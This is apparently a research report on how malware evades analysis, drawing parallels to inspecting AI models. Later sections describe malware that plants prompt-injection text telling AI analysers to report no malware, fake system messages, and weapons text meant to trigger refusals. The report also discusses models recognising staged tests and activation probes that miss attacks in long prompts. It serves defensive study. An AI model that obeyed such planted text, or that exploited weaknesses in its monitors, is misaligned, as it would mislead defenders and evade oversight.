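The definition covers every possible check, including those nobody has invented yet. A check helps malware only if the program then behaves differently, which would change the trace.

They derived five requirements from this definition. The analysis system must have more privilege than the malware can obtain. If the system has side effects, the program must be unable to detect them without making a request that the system can intercept. Instructions, exceptions and time measurements must all give the same results as they would without the analysis system.

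Ether uses features that processor manufacturers added to support virtual machines. Ordinary instructions run directly on the physical processor, so there are no emulation errors for malware to detect, but the processor hands control to the supervising software when certain events occur. To follow a program, Ether sets the processor to stop after every instruction. It then intercepts the few instructions that could reveal this setting and returns false results.

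In a test on 15 kinds of packing, an unpacker built on Ether recovered the hidden code from all 15. An unpacker based on an emulator succeeded with 12, and one that ran inside the guest succeeded with 6. Using Ether to record only system calls reduced performance by 0.4% to 72%, depending on the task, and using it to follow every instruction was too slow for real-time use.

Ether was designed to hide the analysis system but not the virtual machine. It also couldn't control outside clocks, and Dinaburg and colleagues wrote "Nothing we can really do" about them in their conference slides. By 2011 other researchers had detected Ether with a timing check that used only clocks inside the machine, according to the BareBox paper.

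Moving the tool outside the guest also creates a problem called the semantic gap. A tool inside the guest can query Windows for the name of the file a program has just opened. Ether instead detects that the program made a system call with a certain number. It has to translate the number into a name, find the call's arguments in the guest's memory and interpret them, and each step depends on the version of Windows. It even has to find the name of the running program in the operating system's own records in memory.

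This interpretation assumes that the records are accurate and are where the analyst expects them. Malware with the operating system's privileges can alter the records, and an outside observer will then read the memory correctly but reconstruct a false picture from it. Maffia and colleagues say the difficulty of bridging the gap has limited the use of outside tools.

### Why a perfectly undetectable virtual machine is impractical

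Garfinkel and colleagues argued that better engineering would not solve the problem, because hiding one difference tends to create another. They pointed out that a virtual machine shares physical resources with its supervising layer. For example, processors keep a small table of recently used memory addresses, and the supervising layer occupies some of its entries. The researchers wrote a program that measured the table's size twice, the second time while repeatedly triggering the supervising layer. In a virtual machine, the table appeared smaller the second time.

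The supervising layer could hide this by simulating a table of the full size. But programs can measure the processor's other fast memories in the same way, and simulating all of them would require processing every memory access in software. This would be extremely slow, so the virtual machine would also need a false clock that kept the durations of all operations in the right proportion to one another. To hide completely, the supervising layer would have to simulate the entire computer cycle by cycle.

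Emulators that reproduce only a computer's logical behaviour slow it down about tenfold. Garfinkel and colleagues put the slowdown at about 25,000 times for cycle-accurate simulators, which also reproduce its timing, so one second of the program's time takes nearly seven hours. An outside clock would reveal that delay at once. The more work the supervising layer does to make the clocks inside the machine look right, the further the machine falls behind clocks outside. Adding random errors to the clocks doesn't help, because a program can detect the randomness.

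This argument is about what is practical to build, and it assumes a determined attacker and an analyst who only hides. Garfinkel and colleagues left out defences that modify the malware to disable its checks, because the analyst would have to know the checks in advance. The point about outside clocks applies only to machines with a network connection. Without one, perfect simulation remains possible in principle, though malware could still be written not to run on any computer that seemed decades out of date.

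They also thought analysts had little reason to worry, because companies were moving their servers to virtual machines. Malware that avoided virtual machines would pass up a growing number of valuable targets, and a virtual machine would be only weak evidence of an analyst. But this reasoning doesn't extend to signs that an analysis tool is running or that no one is using the computer, which remain rare on the computers attackers want to reach.

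### Physical machines

If analysts can't hide a virtual machine from malware, they can run the malware on a physical computer. The main difficulty is cleaning up afterwards. A virtual machine can return to a saved state within seconds, whereas a physical computer normally has to restore its disk and restart. BareBox avoids the restart by keeping a copy of the clean system in a reserved part of memory. After each run, a small separate operating system restores that copy, and the malware's changes to the disk are discarded. The whole process takes about four seconds.

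With 15 seconds allowed for each sample, BareBox analysed 2.7 samples a minute, compared with 0.85 for a physical machine that had to restart, 2.6 for VirtualBox (a virtual machine) and 3.7 for QEMU. BareBox was about as fast as VirtualBox, but each copy needs a whole computer, while one server can run many virtual machines at once.

To test whether malware behaved differently on BareBox, Kirat and colleagues chose 42 samples from seven families known to detect virtual machines and emulators. They ran each sample for a minute in three environments and counted the system calls it used for network communication. The table starts with the family whose network activity dropped most under VMware.

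| Family | Emulator (QEMU) | Virtual machine (VMware) | Physical machine (BareBox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebhip | 55 | 10 | 346 |
| Sdbot | 30 | 45 | 152 |
| Armadillo-4 | 58 | 82 | 172 |
| Telock | 34 | 107 | 205 |
| Conficker | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Agobot | 3 | 48 | 50 |
| Zlob/Zeus | 176 | 406 | 408 |

Every family was most active on the physical machine, BareBox, but the difference varied greatly. Rebhip produced almost no network activity in VMware, while Zlob/Zeus produced almost as much there as on BareBox. Agobot's network counts were nearly equal in the two environments, but it started 50 new processes on BareBox and only 3 in VMware, so network activity alone can miss differences in behavior.

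BareBox still runs its monitoring tool inside Windows, because a physical computer has no supervising layer to put it in. The tool records system calls and hides from ordinary programs. Malware with the operating system's privileges could find it by searching memory, so BareBox prevents new drivers from loading, but malware could notice that restriction too. More detailed monitoring would make the system slower and easier to detect. Kirat and colleagues describe a constant tension between the quality, efficiency and stealth of an analysis.

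Their later system, BareCloud, has no monitoring tool in the machine. The program that launches the malware deletes itself. Network equipment records the traffic, and after the run the analyst compares the disk with its original contents. This gives the malware much less to detect, but BareCloud can't show which processes the malware started or what it did in memory. It can also miss a changed file if the malware leaves the file's size and dates as they were, because BareCloud, too, has to reconstruct files from raw data and doesn't compare their full contents.

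This limited view can still expose evasion. BareCloud runs each sample at the same time on a physical machine, in Ether, in Anubis and in a VirtualBox sandbox, and measures how far the results differ on a scale from 0 to 1. A large difference suggests that the malware detected Ether, Anubis or VirtualBox, and the analyst doesn't need to know how. On 230 samples the researchers had checked by hand, a threshold of 0.84 caught only 40% of the evasive ones but raised no false alarms. They then applied this threshold to 110,005 samples selected from Anubis submissions and flagged 5,835 as evasive.

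Of the flagged samples, 4,562 made lasting changes in at least one other environment but not in Ether. When the researchers examined such samples by hand, they found that many had detected Ether by its virtual devices. Ether ran instructions on the real processor to avoid QEMU's errors, but the software underneath it still used QEMU's imitations of hard disks and other hardware. Other samples used ordinary timing checks. Ether's developers had proved what a transparent system must do, but the proof couldn't guarantee that a real system, built partly from other people's software, would do it.

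Running malware on a physical machine removes the signs of virtualisation, but the machine can still look like a laboratory. Malware can wait for a user to do something, and simulating a user on a physical machine without leaving a trace is difficult. It can also look for unusual hardware, and hardware is harder to vary on a physical computer than on a virtual one. The malware record suggests that an observer is easier to hide than an artificial setting. If AI models follow the same pattern, a model should be able to recognise a staged test more easily than a probe that only reads its activations. Hiding the observer also does not stop malware that waits for the analysis to end, a tactic that Gardiner and colleagues note works even against a fully transparent system.

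## How does malware outlast an observer it has not detected?

Malware can evade an analyst it has not detected. Afianian and colleagues point out that a sandbox runs each sample for a limited time and observes only the path the program takes on that run. Malware can stall, delaying its harmful behaviour until the observation period ends. It can also make that behaviour depend on a trigger, such as a date, a command from the malware's author or the presence of a particular victim's machine, so a run without the trigger does not reveal it. Code that waits for a trigger is traditionally called a logic bomb.

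Making a sandbox harder to detect doesn't stop malware from sleeping for an hour, or from checking the date and exiting, because the malware does the same on an unobserved computer. Even an undetectable sandbox would therefore record an accurate trace of harmless behavior. An undetectable probe would do the same on a backdoored language model if nobody had typed the trigger.

### Stalling and skipped delays

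The simplest way for malware to stall is to request a pause from the operating system. Nap, a botnet program from 2013, requested a ten-minute pause. Many sandboxes stop earlier than that, so some now skip or shorten the pause. This sometimes backfires. Afianian and colleagues describe malware that waits a set time for user activity and stays inactive if there is none. Shortening the wait left no time for that activity, so the malware stayed inactive.

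Malware can also fill the observation period with useless work. The spyware Rombertik wrote about 960 million bytes of random data to memory, which left the sandbox no pause to skip. Logging all those writes could also overwhelm the analyst's tools. Other malware encrypts its harmful code with a weak key, then tries possible keys until one works. A sandbox can't skip this work, because the code stays encrypted until the search succeeds.

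In *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) measured how long commercial sandboxes run a sample. They wrote a harmless program that contacted their server every ten seconds, then submitted it to public sandboxes and to VirusTotal, a service that shares files with antivirus companies. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it, none for more than about four minutes at a time. Only four shortened the program's pauses, so malware that waited ten minutes before acting would have outlasted the other 28.

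### How long a sample needs to run

Küchler and colleagues then ran 100,000 programs, about 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each in an emulator. They skipped the programs' pauses but recorded how long each would have lasted. To measure new behaviour, they counted basic blocks, which are short stretches of code with no branches. Counting system calls would have been misleading, because a program that encrypts thousands of files makes thousands of calls from the same few blocks.

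Of the malicious samples that ran properly, more than 70% finished within two minutes, and 98% of all the code blocks that ran did so in that time. Even among samples still running after 15 minutes, over 90% of the code blocks had run within the first minute. System calls kept accumulating steadily, but mostly from code the researchers had already seen. A machine-learning classifier was also most accurate with data from the first two minutes.

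Long pauses were rare. About 14% of the malicious samples requested a pause, and three quarters of those paused for less than a minute in total. Of all malicious samples, 3.1% paused for more than three minutes and 2.3% for more than ten. Küchler and colleagues concluded that a sandbox will miss 2% to 3% of samples entirely if it doesn't skip pauses.

The 98% is a share of the code that ran within 15 minutes, so it leaves out any code that would have run later or under other conditions. The researchers estimate that less than a quarter of the samples' code ran at all. Some of the rest was surely error handling, but some was harmful. Samples of Blackmoon, which steals banking details, looked for particular programs to infect and exited when they found none of them running, so more time would not have helped. The study also left out about a tenth of the samples because they did very little,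 and these probably include some that detected the emulator.

The right running time also depends on what the analyst wants to learn. Küchler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which samples ran for an hour. The first five minutes revealed 95% of the network protocols, but only 23.6% of the addresses the malware contacted. In *The rhythm of execution*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of getting more useful data at 0.092 after three minutes and 0.074 after five. The two extra minutes bring little, but the probability after five minutes is still well above zero.

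### What malware waits for

Some malware waits for a simple trigger. The Michelangelo virus delivered its payload only on 6 March, Michelangelo's birthday. The Kriz virus copied itself into a system folder on its first run and did nothing harmful until it found that copy on a later run. Bots, programs that let an attacker control infected computers remotely, wait for commands. A bot may recognise more than a hundred commands but may never receive any of them in a sandbox.

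Other malware activates only on a particular target. Stuxnet looked for a specific industrial control system and stayed dormant on other computers. Even a sandbox that looked exactly like an ordinary office computer would not have triggered it.

An analyst can change the date, install more software and run the sample again, but each run tests only one guess. The analyst is unlikely to guess an unknown command, and most changes don't affect how the program behaves. Two groups of researchers therefore looked for ways to work out the trigger from the program itself.

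### Exploring several paths from one run

*Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes a tool that runs a program down both sides of branches that depend on outside data, such as the time, a file or a network message. The tool labels this data when the program reads it and tracks the labels as the program copies the data and calculates with it. When a branch depends on labelled data, the tool saves a snapshot of the program's memory and lets the program continue. Once that path ends, or after 20 seconds, the tool restores the snapshot, changes the data so that the branch goes the other way, and runs the program from there.

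Their example is a program that reads a number x and prints a message only if x is greater than 0 and less than 2. If x is 2, the first check succeeds and the second fails, and the tool saves a snapshot at each. When the program tries to exit, the tool returns to the second check and looks for a value that satisfies both conditions. It finds x = 1, and the program prints the message. The tool then returns to the first check and picks a value that fails it, such as 0, and the program exits. In one run, the tool has covered all three paths and found which input leads to the message.

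When the tool changes x, it must also change any stored value that depends on x, such as x + 10, or the program may crash or follow a path that no real input could produce. The tool therefore records how each labelled value depends on the original input, but it can handle only linear relations. It can't rewind a remote server, so it blocks network traffic, makes connections appear to succeed and supplies random characters as the replies. When a bot compares these characters with its list of commands, the tool identifies the commands and explores what each one does.

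Moser and colleagues tested the tool on 308 malware samples from 92 families. Of these, 172 based at least one branch on labelled data. Exploring the other branches increased the amount of code that ran by more than 10% in 151 samples and by more than 200% in 43. The largest increase, over 3,400%, came from a worm that ran its payload only if its file name contained a certain string, which it didn't in the sandbox. Not all the extra code was informative, because the alternative to a normal run was often an immediate exit.

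### Solving for the trigger

Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, took a similar approach but used a more powerful solver. Their tool, MineSweeper, suggests inputs that might act as triggers, and the analyst chooses among them. MineSweeper represents the chosen inputs by symbols instead of actual values. In their tests, more than 99.99% of instructions didn't involve the symbols and ran normally. At each branch that does involve them, MineSweeper builds a formula for each outcome, stating the conditions the inputs must meet for the program to reach it. The solver either finds values that satisfy the formula, shows that none exist or runs out of time. If it finds values, MineSweeper runs the program with them, and the analyst can watch the hidden behaviour.

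For the worm NetSky, the conditions for an attack amounted to

day = 26 and month = 2 and year = 2004 and (hour = 6 or hour = 7 or hour = 8)

so the worm attacked between 6 and 9 a.m. on 26 February 2004. This agreed with a security company's published description. The researchers tested four real programs.

| Program | Trigger | Branches that depended on it | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom (worm) | Date and time | 11 | 28 minutes |
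| NetSky (worm) | Date and time | 6 | 9 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger (commercial software) | Title of the active window | 2 | 2 minutes |
| TFN (attack tool) | Command from the network | 14 | 21 minutes |

MineSweeper found all the known triggered behaviour in the first three programs. The test covered only four programs, however, and none had a trigger designed to defeat a solver. MineSweeper also needed help with Perfect Keylogger. It branched on every character of the window title and made very slow progress until the researchers gave it a summary of what the text-searching function does.

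### Why path exploration runs out

Each independent two-way branch doubles the number of paths, so ten branches give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths and twenty give more than a million. If every path used the full 20 seconds that Moser and colleagues allowed, exploring them all would take nearly six hours for ten branches and about eight months for twenty. The researchers stopped after 100 seconds per sample, when 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths.

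The number of paths grows more slowly if the checks form a chain and the program stops at the first failure, so ten checks produce only eleven paths. NetSky's date checks work much like this, which helps explain why MineSweeper could finish in minutes. But a malware author who knows about the method can deliberately add independent branches. Moser and colleagues suggest treating a sudden, very large increase in paths as a sign of malice, so the analyst at least knows where to look.

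Some conditions are also too hard to solve. A one-way hash function easily turns an input into a number, but recovering the input from that number is impractical. If a program contains only the hash of its trigger and compares it with the hash of each input, neither tool can work out the trigger. The analyst can still force the branch and see what the code does, without learning what would set it off. However, the program may crash because forcing the branch can leave its data inconsistent.

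Forcing the branch fails if the code behind it is encrypted with a key derived from some feature of the victim's machine, such as a hardware serial number. On any other computer, the program computes the wrong key and the code stays unreadable. Brumley and colleagues also note that no tool can find every trigger in every program, because such a tool could solve the halting problem, which means deciding whether any given program ever stops, and that is provably impossible.

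Afianian and colleagues recommend path exploration as the defence with the most potential, since in principle it works against every kind of evasion, but Küchler and colleagues consider it too slow for services that process large numbers of samples. AI models present a more basic obstacle, because both tools start from explicit branches in the program's code and a trained network has no such branch for its trigger.

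### Comparing runs in different environments

It takes less work to run a sample in two environments and see whether it behaves differently, as BareCloud later did on a large scale. But many programs behave differently from one run to the next anyway. In *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (2010), Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues dealt with this by replaying inputs. They ran the sample on a reference system and recorded its system calls, including everything the operating system returned, then ran it in the sandbox and supplied the same results. With identical inputs, a difference in the sample's behaviour should come from the processor's behaviour or from timing, which suggests that the program detected the sandbox.

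The system detected all six VMware checks that were added, one at a time, to a known bot. Without replay, five of ten malware samples that contained no such checks behaved differently in the two environments and would have been false alarms. With replay, all ten behaved the same in both. The system also flagged all ten samples that used packers known to cause trouble in the QEMU emulator, although some such packers fail there without checking for an emulator.

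Lindorfer and colleagues allowed for random variation by measuring it. Their system, Disarm, ran each sample three times in each of four sandboxes, which between them used two monitoring methods and three installations of Windows. For each run it listed the network activity and the lasting changes to the computer, and it compared two lists a and b by their Jaccard distance:

J(a, b) = 1 − |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|

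where |a ∩ b| is the number of entries in both lists and |a ∪ b| the number in at least one. If the lists share four entries out of ten, the distance is 0.6. Disarm takes the largest distance between runs in two different sandboxes and subtracts the largest distance between runs within either one. If the runs within each sandbox differ by at most 0.1, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Disarm does this for every pair of sandboxes and flags the sample if the highest score exceeds 0.4.

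This threshold classified 99.5% of 185 hand-checked samples correctly, but the researchers had chosen it using those same samples. Disarm then flagged 431 (about 26%) of a further 1,686 samples, for which the researchers had no verified answers. Flagging every sample with any difference in its lasting changes would have raised that share to 59%, but about a quarter of samples showed such a difference between runs in the same sandbox.

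Many of the flagged samples had detected a sandbox, but others only needed software that some of the sandboxes lacked, such as Microsoft Office, Java or a file-sharing program. Comparing sandboxes can therefore expose a trigger condition that is met in one and not in another, but not a date that is in the future for all of them or a delay that outlasts every run. Balzarotti and colleagues acknowledge that malware can evade their system by postponing its checks, and they know of no simple remedy except a longer run.

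*When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2023), a conference talk, extended the comparison to data from 5.6 million real computers. These computers vary in far more ways than four sandboxes do and stay in use for years, but malware that shows malicious behavior on them has already reached its victims.

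## How common is evasion, and what regularities does the record show?

Maffia and colleagues collected early estimates of how much malware evades analysis and found that they varied widely. In 2008, Chen and colleagues reported that 40% of 6,900 malicious programs behaved less maliciously under a debugger or in a virtual machine. A year later, Bayer and colleagues found checks aimed at the Anubis sandbox in only 0.03% of about 900,000 samples, although another 12% stopped without doing much, which could also be evasion. In 2012, Branco and colleagues found virtual-machine checks in 81% of 883 samples. The estimates differ partly because the first counts changes in behaviour, the second counts checks for one sandbox, and the third counts checks for any virtual machine.

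### Counting evasive programs

Maffia and colleagues ran 183,340 Windows programs under a tool that detects 53 published evasion techniques. Malware often exits when it finds a sign of analysis, which would usually prevent the tool from recording a second technique, so the tool also gives the program false answers. It does this for only 17 techniques, because most of the others couldn't detect the tool anyway. For example, 20 of the 21 debugger checks needed no false answer, since the tool isn't a debugger. Each false answer also slows the program, and programs already took about twice as long to run under the tool.

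The largest group contained 100,000 malware samples, 20,000 for each year from 2016 to 2020. A second group held 100 recent samples from each of 697 malware families. The researchers added 3,769 samples from campaigns aimed at specific victims and 9,871 harmless programs from a public software repository. Each program ran for five minutes in a virtual machine.

About 85% of the malware started, but only half of the harmless programs did, mostly because the rest lacked components that an installer would have supplied. The percentages in the table are shares of the programs that started.

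| Group | Programs that started | Used at least one evasion technique |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, 2016 | 17,094 | 32.0% |
| Malware, 2017 | 18,367 | 32.0% |
| Malware, 2018 | 18,852 | 29.8% |
| Malware, 2019 | 17,173 | 35.8% |
| Malware, 2020 | 18,306 | 40.4% |
| Recent malware, by family | 59,468 | 42.1% |
| Targeted campaigns | 3,601 | 29.6% |
| Harmless programs | 4,905 | 8.4% |

Evasion became more common only after 2018, and even in 2020 most malware used none of the 53 evasion techniques. Malware from targeted campaigns was no more evasive than the rest, which surprised the researchers. An evasive sample typically used a single technique, although samples from one family used 34.

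Nearly half of the malware samples made their first check in the first tenth of the run, but 11% were still using evasion techniques in the last tenth. In about three quarters of the samples, only 10% of the actions that affected files, settings or the network came before the first check, and 77% came after the last one. This is what one would expect if the malware checked its surroundings, accepted the false answers it received, and then began its main activity.

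The true rates may be higher, because the tool recognises only published techniques. A few per cent of the malware samples did very little, and some of them may have detected the tool by an undocumented method. Maffia and colleagues think it more likely that these samples lacked a component or couldn't reach a server that had since shut down.

### Which checks change what a program does

A program may read the same information for reasons other than detecting analysis. To find out how often this happens, the researchers took ten common techniques and 10,000 samples that used them. They ran each sample twice, hiding the sign of analysis in one run and showing it in the other. A program that was checking for analysis should behave differently in the two runs.

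| What the program checked | Cases with the same behaviour in both runs |
|---|---|
| Four very common items (see below) | about 92% |
| Free disk space | 33% |
| Amount of memory | 26% |
| Elapsed time, by the processor's own counter | 6% |
| Presence of a debugger (three techniques) | 4% |

Lists of evasion techniques often include all four items in the first row: the time since the computer last started, the processor's report of whether it is running a virtual machine, the position of the mouse pointer and the number of processor cores. But programs also use the time since startup to estimate how long a task will take, and the pointer's position to place a menu. Some compilers insert two of these checks automatically, so the programmer may not know they are there.

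Maffia and colleagues left the four items out of their totals. More than half of the programs in every group checked how long the computer had been running, so counting even that one item would have made most harmless programs look evasive.

Debugger checks were much more informative, because they nearly always affected what the malware did next. But the experiment shows only that a program reacts to a debugger, not that it is malicious, since copy-protected software would react the same way.

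### How much a sign of evasion proves

Suppose that 1% of the files reaching a scanner are malware, and that the scanner flags every file that uses an evasion technique. At the rates for 2020 malware and harmless programs, 10,000 files would produce these flags:

malware: 100 × 0.404 ≈ 40

harmless: 9,900 × 0.084 ≈ 832

The probability that a flagged file is malware is therefore

40 / (40 + 832) ≈ 0.046

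or about 4.6%. The flag has made malware nearly five times as likely as it was before, but harmless files are so much more numerous that they still account for more than 95% of the flags. For half of the flagged files to be malware, the rate among harmless programs would have to fall from 8.4% to about 0.4%. The absence of a flag proves even less, because it lowers the probability of malware only from 1% to about 0.65%.

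The result depends heavily on where the files come from. If half of them were malware, as might happen if users submitted only files they already distrusted, a flag would be right about 83% of the time. The 8.4% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the harmless collection consisted mainly of free and open-source programs and contained few commercial games, which often include protectors with built-in evasion techniques. A more typical collection might produce more false alarms.

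### The decline of virtual-machine checks

Between 2016 and 2020, debugger checks and timing techniques became more common, while virtual-machine checks became rarer. Maffia and colleagues report that about 80% of recent malware checks for a debugger and about 20% for a virtual machine. These must be percentages of the evasive samples, since only 40% of the 2020 malware used any evasive technique. The most common technique in 2016 and 2017 detected a virtual machine by the manufacturer's code in its network address. It fell to eighth place by 2018 and out of the top twenty by 2020.

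Maffia and colleagues suggest that malware would now miss too many targets if it avoided virtual machines, because so many companies run their servers on them. Garfinkel and colleagues predicted this in 2007. But this is only a possible explanation, and the researchers did not ask any malware authors. Checks for a small disk or little memory also became rarer, which the spread of virtual servers explains less well.

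In contrast, eSecurity Planet's more recent *When Malware Does Math* (2026), written by an engineer at a security vendor, ranks the avoidance of virtual machines and sandboxes among the more prevalent evasion techniques in current attacks, but gives no figures. One of its examples, LummaC2, measures the distances and angles in the mouse pointer's path to tell a person from a script. Because it looks for a person, this check would still be useful if every computer were virtual. Another example, Blitz, compares the speeds of two kinds of processor work to detect a virtual machine. Blitz is harder to reconcile with the decline, although one example is little evidence of how common a technique is.

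### Malware written for AI analysts

Security companies now also give suspicious files to language models, which can often explain what disguised code does. The model receives the analyst's instructions and the file as one continuous text and cannot reliably separate the two. Malware authors have begun to exploit this by planting text in their files that the model may treat as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, calls such attempts "AI-analysis evasion".

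Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) documented the first public case of malware containing text meant to mislead AI models. In June 2025, somebody uploaded a half-finished program that its author had named Skynet. It contained a passage telling any AI model to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the passage and continued the analysis. Skynet also ran six conventional checks for virtual machines.

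By 2026, such text had appeared in working malware. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that the company links, with high confidence, to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and failed operations. They imitate the format of an automated analysis system, apparently to convince an AI agent that its session has broken down and it should stop. The program does little else to resist analysis.

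Other malware authors try to make the AI model refuse to analyse their code. In June 2026, as part of a long-running campaign known as Shai-Hulud, attackers placed malware in packages that programmers download from public collections. The file that steals data opens with a comment about biological and nuclear weapons. The computer skips the comment when it runs the program, but an AI model reads it and may decline to continue. According to SC Media, the security company Socket reported the trick. Zscaler's comparison of the campaign's waves lists analysis by AI scanners among the safeguards bypassed on 8 June, but not on 1 or 5 June. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes Socket's finding that signatures, recovering disguised code and behaviour-based rules all still worked.

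Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gave a file from the same campaign to several models. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text. Gemini did the same in its chatbot, but a safety filter blocked its answer when a program called the model directly. Claude's filter blocked the answer in every setting. In the blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the suspicious code when the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. The attackers could therefore suppress the analysis without misleading the model, which would work against any scanner that treats a missing answer as a clean result.

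ESET found a similar comment, a request for help with building a nuclear weapon, in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine (Markovic, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*, 31 August 2026). In other recent attacks, the same group checked for well-known analysis tools. ESET also describes a package whose author repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, presumably to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) before the model reached the malicious code.

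The same idea has spread to skills, sets of instructions that users add to AI agents. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 of them. In every case here except the skills, the AI model is the analyst and the malware is an ordinary program.

### Six predictions about inspecting models

*1. Observation from outside stays hidden longer than observation that alters the subject's surroundings.* Breakpoints change a program's memory and emulators make errors, and malware came to check for both. Maffia and colleagues found that when evasive malware used several kinds of evasion technique, it checked for a debugger first in 88% of cases. Tools that ran outside the guest virtual machine, such as Ether, left fewer traces. If models follow this pattern, they should detect steering, which changes their activations, sooner than a probe, which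 only reads them.

Debugger checks may be common partly because they are easy to write. Other researchers also detected Ether within three years. The comparison with models is loose, because a malware author can write an instruction that searches memory or reads a clock, while a forward pass contains no such instruction unless training happens to produce an equivalent.

*2. Hiding moves to whatever layer the analyst inspects.* Malware writers responded to signature scanners with encrypted and then polymorphic viruses, to sandboxes with environment fingerprinting, and to AI analysts, within a few years, with planted text. By analogy, if developers come to rely on activation monitors, users and tamperers will look for ways to affect the activations, and training that penalises what a monitor detects may affect them unintentionally.

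Malware authors adopt a new disguise only when it is worth the effort. They rarely used the packers that no generic unpacker could handle, probably because simpler ones were good enough. Check Point Research calls malware writing "a conservative craft" and notes that authors left out many features that would have frustrated analysts. The layer that analysts inspect may also be hard to disguise, as with the restored code of a packed program.

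*3. Attackers copy published tricks.* Every technique that Maffia and colleagues counted was already public, often with working examples. In 53% of the families with any evasive samples, all the evasive samples shared at least one technique. Text meant to make an AI model refuse appeared in the Shai-Hulud campaign in June 2026 and in the attack on Ukraine by August. Attackers of activation monitors will probably also start from published research, which gives defenders some warning of what to test.

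This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a study that searches only for published techniques can't show how many attackers invent their own. Samples from one malware family also tend to share code, so a shared technique may have come from an earlier version rather than a publication. The two groups that used text about weapons may have had the same idea independently. The prediction also applies only to people, not to training pressure.

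*4. Signs of evasion also occur in harmless subjects.* Harmless programs also count processors, check for debuggers and use packers. If 1% of programs are malicious, even the more selective list of techniques produces about twenty false alarms for every real detection. Similarly, a language model might mention that it is being tested because a prompt reads like an exam question, or have activations that resemble deception because a user asked for a story about a liar.

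Some signs are much better than others, however. Cohen points out that text engineered to manipulate an analyst is a reason to suspect the file. Few innocent programs are likely to contain such text, apart from security tools and their test data. The prediction therefore applies to signs that have ordinary uses, and each sign needs to be measured separately on harmless cases.

*5. Comparing environments reveals unlisted techniques.* A tool that recognises 53 techniques will miss any others. Maffia and colleagues acknowledge that running a sample in several environments is a better way to detect evasion in general, and earlier researchers had used such comparisons to discover unknown techniques. BareCloud, for example, needed no description of the malware's checks. An inspector could similarly give a model two versions of a task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use,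 and compare the model's behaviour or activations.

The comparison doesn't explain the differences it finds. Some programs behave differently only because one sandbox lacks software they need. A threshold strict enough to avoid such false alarms can miss many evasive samples, as BareCloud's did. With models, any change in the text changes the activations, so the inspector has to know how much difference to expect from harmless rewording. The comparison also won't reveal a backdoor if neither version of the text contains its trigger.

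*6. Checks for a test environment become less useful as tests and real use become more alike.* Malware's checks for virtual machines became less common while businesses increasingly used virtual machines for ordinary work. A model that behaves well only in tests would face the same difficulty if its tests looked like its ordinary work. It could misbehave in a test and be caught, or miss a chance to misbehave because it mistook real use for a test.

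This prediction has the least support of the six. It rests on one five-year trend whose explanation hasn't been tested, and the 2026 account of sandbox avoidance is evidence against it. Companies also adopted virtual machines for their own reasons, which made real computers resemble sandboxes without any work by the analysts. People who test models have to make the test resemble real use, and they can't copy real use completely, because a test of whether a model will cause serious harm must not let the harm happen.

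## How reliable are activation monitors when nothing resists them?

Some malware does nothing in a sandbox only because it lacks a component or can't reach its server. Activation monitors also fail for ordinary reasons, and an inspector needs to know how often before treating a missed case as a sign that a model or a user is hiding something.

Google's cyberattack probes for Gemini are the clearest public example of activation monitors in a live service. Kramár and colleagues described the work behind them in January 2026 and cited Anthropic research which found that similar probes were promising for detecting misuse and needed little compute. Cyberattacks are hard for a monitor to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and both sound like ordinary programmers. The probes in the study read only the user's input, so their error rates don't show how well a probe would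 detect misbehaviour by the model itself.

### From short inputs to long ones

A model computes a separate activation vector for every token, so a probe has to combine many scores into one verdict. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose harmless tokens score −1, malicious tokens score +5, and the probe flags any average above zero. A 40-token prompt with 20 malicious tokens averages +2, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens appear alongside 900,000 tokens of harmless program code, the average is almost −1 and the probe doesn't flag the prompt.

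Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which they made by adding whole collections of code to short requests. The averaging probe missed 13.7% of the attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight in the average, still missed 87.9% of the attacks in long prompts.

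Using the highest score instead of the average removes the dilution but causes false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a 40-token prompt almost never sets off the probe, but a 900,000-token prompt sets it off about 59% of the time. One probe of this kind missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. A variant with more adjustable parts flagged 82% of those harmless prompts.

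The probe that the researchers selected for further tests averages the scores within each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token and prevents distant harmless code from diluting an attack's score. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently produced a similar design that also uses the highest scores.

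| Classifier | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Probe, ten-token windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
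| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
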